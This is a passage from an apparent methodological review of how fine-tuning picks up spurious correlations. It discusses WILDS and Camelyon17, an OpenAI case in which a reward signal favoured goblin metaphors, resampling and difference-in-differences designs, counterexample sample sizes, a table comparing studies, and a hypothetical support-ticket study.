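The best-known attempt at realism is *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled with experts in fields such as ecology and medicine. They judge realism separately for the data, the task and the shift between training and test. For example, training a pedestrian detector only on daytime photographs and testing it only at night would be an unrealistic shift, because anyone building a real detector would train it on both.

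In one of the datasets, Camelyon17, a model decides whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains a tumour. The patches come from 50 slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. Koh and colleagues trained on three hospitals and tested on another, which they chose because its slides looked the most different. Over ten runs, average accuracy was 93.2% on other patches from the training slides and 70.3% at the new hospital. When they moved one of the new hospital's slides into the training data, accuracy on its other nine slides rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so the gap wasn't simply due to harder slides.

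This resembles the pneumonia detector, except that knowing the hospital doesn't help a model predict the label, because Koh and colleagues balanced the classes at every hospital. The model may still have learned a correlation that holds only at the training hospitals. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) mentions artefacts of staining and sample collection, and a certain shade of purple could go with tumours under the three training hospitals' stains but not under the new hospital's. Or the new stain may just have been unfamiliar. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes a taxonomy that separates these cases. In a correlation shift, a spurious correlation changes or reverses at test time, while in a diversity shift the test inputs are of a kind the model never saw. Either could explain the fall in accuracy at the new hospital.

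Koh and colleagues also trained this model from scratch, so the result isn't about fine-tuning. Others have since fine-tuned pretrained models on WILDS data. For example, *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) reports results for four versions of CLIP on the camera-trap and satellite images. This is closer to ordinary practice, but accuracy at a new location still doesn't show which feature the model relied on.

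We can't use WILDS to estimate how common the problem is either, because it includes only datasets with a large drop in performance. Koh and colleagues examined several realistic shifts that caused no appreciable drop, among them Yelp reviews by new users and road scenes from new places, and left them out. This is sensible for a benchmark for comparing remedies, but an estimate of how often fine-tuning goes wrong would have to count the excluded datasets too.

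On many benchmarks of this kind, models that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate on new data, a pattern called accuracy on the line. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* attributes this pattern to test sets that lack the shifts that would make a spurious correlation harmful, so the pattern may not mean that spurious correlations seldom do harm. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, add that averaging over mixed test examples can hide the damage. Their method, OODSelect, searches the test data for coherent subsets where the pattern doesn't hold, and it finds them in widely used benchmarks. Such a search can turn up some subsets by chance, so a study that relies on one should confirm the results with models that weren't used in the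 search.

### Goblins in a deployed model

Accounts from companies can supply what benchmarks lack: a real product, an ordinary training pipeline and a feature that nobody chose. With GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces this partly to the training of "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality, during which the company unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors with creatures.

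According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so it mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per response as the other modes. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that OpenAI had its coding agent compare training outputs with and without the creature words. One reward signal gave higher scores to answers with creatures than to otherwise similar answers without them.

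That comparison is good evidence about the reward signal but weaker evidence about the model. To show that the reward caused the spread to other modes, OpenAI would have to retrain the model with only that reward removed, which is very expensive at this scale. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026 and also removed the reward, so if goblins later became less common, that wouldn't show which change was responsible.

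Goblins are also easy to notice, and employees kept reporting them. If the rewards had favoured slightly more cautious investment advice, probably nobody would have complained. Documented cases therefore show that something can happen in deployment, but they are a poor guide to what usually happens, because people report only the habits they notice.

### Why control and realism conflict

Natural datasets rarely come with a matching version that lacks the spurious correlation, and making one changes more than the correlation. For example, deleting enough pneumonia cases from the Mount Sinai X-rays to match the NIH rate would remove about 98% of Mount Sinai's pneumonia images. A model trained on the rest might do worse simply because it had seen so little pneumonia. Zech and colleagues instead sampled both hospitals to the same rate, which made the comparison fair but gave neither hospital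 its natural rate.

There are three partial ways around this.

Matched resampling draws real examples in different proportions, so the two copies of the dataset can have the same size and the same balance of labels. However, the rarest group limits the size of both copies, and the selection can create a correlation that was hardly there before. Among the restaurant reviews that Africa and Mani used, for example, 4,038 fitted the link between ambiance and praise after filtering, and 4,279 counterexamples were available for testing. If these are all the reviews, the pattern originally held in slightly less than half of them, and ordinary fine-tuning would probably have taught a model little about ambiance.

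Another option is to plant a known feature in natural data, as Shuieh and colleagues did with dates in answers to reading questions. Counterexamples are then easy to make, but König and colleagues point out that injected signals alter the training recipe. In the privacy studies they discuss, the resulting drop in accuracy ranged from almost nothing to 5%. A planted feature is perhaps most useful for checking the study's other methods. If a discovery method misses a planted phrase of moderate strength, its failure to find other features is little evidence that they are absent.

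The third option is a natural experiment, in which an organisation changes the correlation for its own reasons. A hospital buys a new scanner, or a moderation team replaces its annotators. Researchers can fine-tune one copy of a model on data from before the change and another on data from after it. Since other things also change over time, they need a comparison group that the event didn't affect:

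effect = (R_after − R_before) in the affected group − (R_after − R_before) in the comparison group

If reliance falls from 0.20 to 0.06 in the affected group and from 0.10 to 0.08 in the other, the estimated effect is −0.12. This design, difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the event. König and colleagues describe its use in research on memorisation, along with a related design that compares cases just above and just below an arbitrary cut-off. When a new form takes effect on a known date, that date can serve as the cut-off, because messages from the week before and the week after should differ little except in the form.

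### How many counterexamples

If a model gets a share p of n independent counterexamples right, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model is right on 70% of the examples that go against a correlation, testing it on 100 such counterexamples measures its accuracy with a margin of error of 9 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 3 points takes about 900 counterexamples. If only 3% of ordinary examples go against the correlation, researchers have to label about 30,000 of them to find that many.

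The margin of error for comparing two models can be larger or smaller than for measuring one, depending on whether both answer the same counterexamples. If each model answers a different set of 900, the margin on the difference is about 4.2 percentage points. If both answer the same 900, and exactly one is right on 10% of them, the margin is only about 2 points. Researchers should therefore give every copy of the model the same test.

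The formula assumes that the counterexamples are independent, and natural ones often aren't. Suppose the 900 come from 90 customers with ten messages each, and errors on messages from the same customer have a correlation of 0.2. The usual correction divides 900 by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8, which leaves the equivalent of about 320 independent examples and a margin of 5 points. Camelyon17 has the same problem, because its 85,054 test patches come from ten slides at one hospital.

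Accuracy also varies between training runs, and adding test images would not reduce this variation. At the new hospital in Camelyon17, accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across runs that differed only in their random seed. The 95% margin of error is therefore about 4.6 points for an average of ten runs and about 16 points for an average of three.

### How existing studies compare

The table shows how well the main studies meet each requirement. "Part" means a study meets a requirement only approximately or only in some of its experiments. The rating for model and recipe is based on what was usual when the study appeared. The rating for counterexamples is based on whether there were enough to support the study's main comparison.

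| Study | Real data | Natural strength | Feature not chosen in advance | Usual model and recipe | Baseline or control | Causal check | Several tasks | New topic or source | Enough counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zech and colleagues, X-rays | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | Control | Part | No | Yes | Part |
| Sagawa and colleagues, Waterbirds and others | Part | Part | No | Yes | Neither | No | Yes | No | Part |
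| Tu and colleagues, word overlap | Part | Yes | No | Yes | Neither | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Koh and colleagues, WILDS | Yes | Part | Part | Part | Neither | No | Yes | Yes | Part |
| Yang and colleagues, SpuriVerse | Part | Yes | Yes | No | Baseline | Part | Part | No | Part |
| Mateos Salles and colleagues, tokens | Part | No | No | Yes | Control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Matton and colleagues, biographies and maths | Part | Part | No | Yes | Both | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
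| Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, Reddit | Yes | No | No | Yes | Baseline | No | No | Yes | Part |
| Fomin, malicious prompts | Part | Part | Part | No | Neither | Part | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ravuru and Srivastava, UNMASK | Part | Yes | Yes | Part | Neither | Yes | Yes | No | Part |

Only Matton and colleagues have both a baseline and a clean control, but they chose the features themselves. SpuriVerse and UNMASK, which draw their features from errors or data, lack a clean control.

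### A worked design

The following study and its numbers are hypothetical. A software company wants to fine-tune a current open-weight model to sort support tickets into billing questions and technical faults. It has 40,000 tickets that its staff labelled as part of their work. Resellers, who mostly write about invoices, send their tickets through a portal that adds a fixed header at the top. Of the tickets with the header, 85% are about billing, compared with 35% of the rest. The odds ratio between the header and billing is about 10, close to that between gender and job in the biographies.

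Nobody tells the researchers about the header. They run a discovery method on a separate set of older tickets and get a list of candidate features. They also run it on a second version of those tickets, in which they have planted a harmless phrase at a similar strength, to check that the method can find it. The company then decides which candidates are irrelevant to the task. It rules that a reseller's report of an outage should go to the engineers regardless of its header, so the header is spurious. The researchers pick features at random from the remaining list, because picking the strongest would exaggerate the size of a typical effect.

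For the header, they draw two training sets of 10,000 tickets.

| Tickets | Header, billing | Header, fault | No header, billing | No header, fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40,000 | 6,800 | 1,200 | 11,200 | 20,800 |
| Natural copy | 1,700 | 300 | 2,800 | 5,200 |
| Resampled copy | 900 | 1,100 | 3,600 | 4,400 |

In both copies, 20% of the tickets have the header and 45% are about billing. The copies differ only in the correlation between the header and billing. Matching them this way means discarding three quarters of the data, because the company has just 1,200 reseller tickets about faults and the resampled copy needs 1,100 of them.

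A second pair of training sets avoids that drawback. One contains all 40,000 tickets unchanged. For the other, the researchers remove the header from every ticket and then add it to a random 20%. This keeps the full dataset and breaks the link between the header and billing, but other signs of a reseller, such as product codes, still correlate with billing. The resampled copy weakens those signs too, so each control offsets the other's weakness.

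The researchers fine-tune the model ten times on each of the four sets, using the company's usual settings. For the baseline, they give the pretrained model an instruction and a few examples in which header and label are unrelated. They then measure how much adding the header raises the probability of "billing" on tickets from later months and from customers who don't appear in the training data.

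Suppose R is 0.02 in the pretrained model. After fine-tuning on the small sets, it is 0.16 with the natural copy and 0.03 with the resampled one. With the large sets, it is 0.15 and 0.04. The correlation has then added 0.13 to R in the small sets and 0.11 in the large ones, and the models inherited almost none of their reliance on the header from pretraining. If R were 0.15 in all four fine-tuned models, the correlation with the header would not be the cause. To check for other traces of the resellers, the researchers delete the header from reseller tickets about faults. If the model trained on the natural copy still sends more of these tickets to billing than the model trained on the resampled copy, it has probably learned to use some of those traces.

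They also need 900 counterexamples. Reseller tickets about faults are only 3% of the total, but a search for the header finds all the reseller tickets, and 15% of those are about faults. Staff therefore need to label only 6,000 tickets instead of 30,000. Searching can't reduce the labeling in this way for a feature it can't pick out, such as an irritated tone.

In March, the resellers' portal drops the header, which provides a natural check on the artificial edits. Suppose a model trained on the old tickets gets 64% of the resellers' fault tickets right just before the change and 82% after it, while its accuracy on other customers' fault tickets rises from 90% to 91%. The difference-in-differences estimate is then 17 points. If deleting the header by hand from the older tickets improves accuracy by about as much, the edits approximate the real change well. If the gain is only 5 points, something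 else about the resellers' tickets probably changed in March.

To test the model outside the training topic, the researchers use tickets about a product that the training data doesn't cover. If the company also fine-tunes the model to write replies, the researchers ask it about unrelated subjects and count how often it mentions invoices.

This study would cover only one company. To estimate how often ordinary fine-tuning creates a shortcut, the researchers would have to repeat it at other organisations, chosen without regard to whether their data look suspicious. Even 20 organisations would give only a rough estimate. If none of their datasets produced a shortcut, the true rate could still be as high as 14%.
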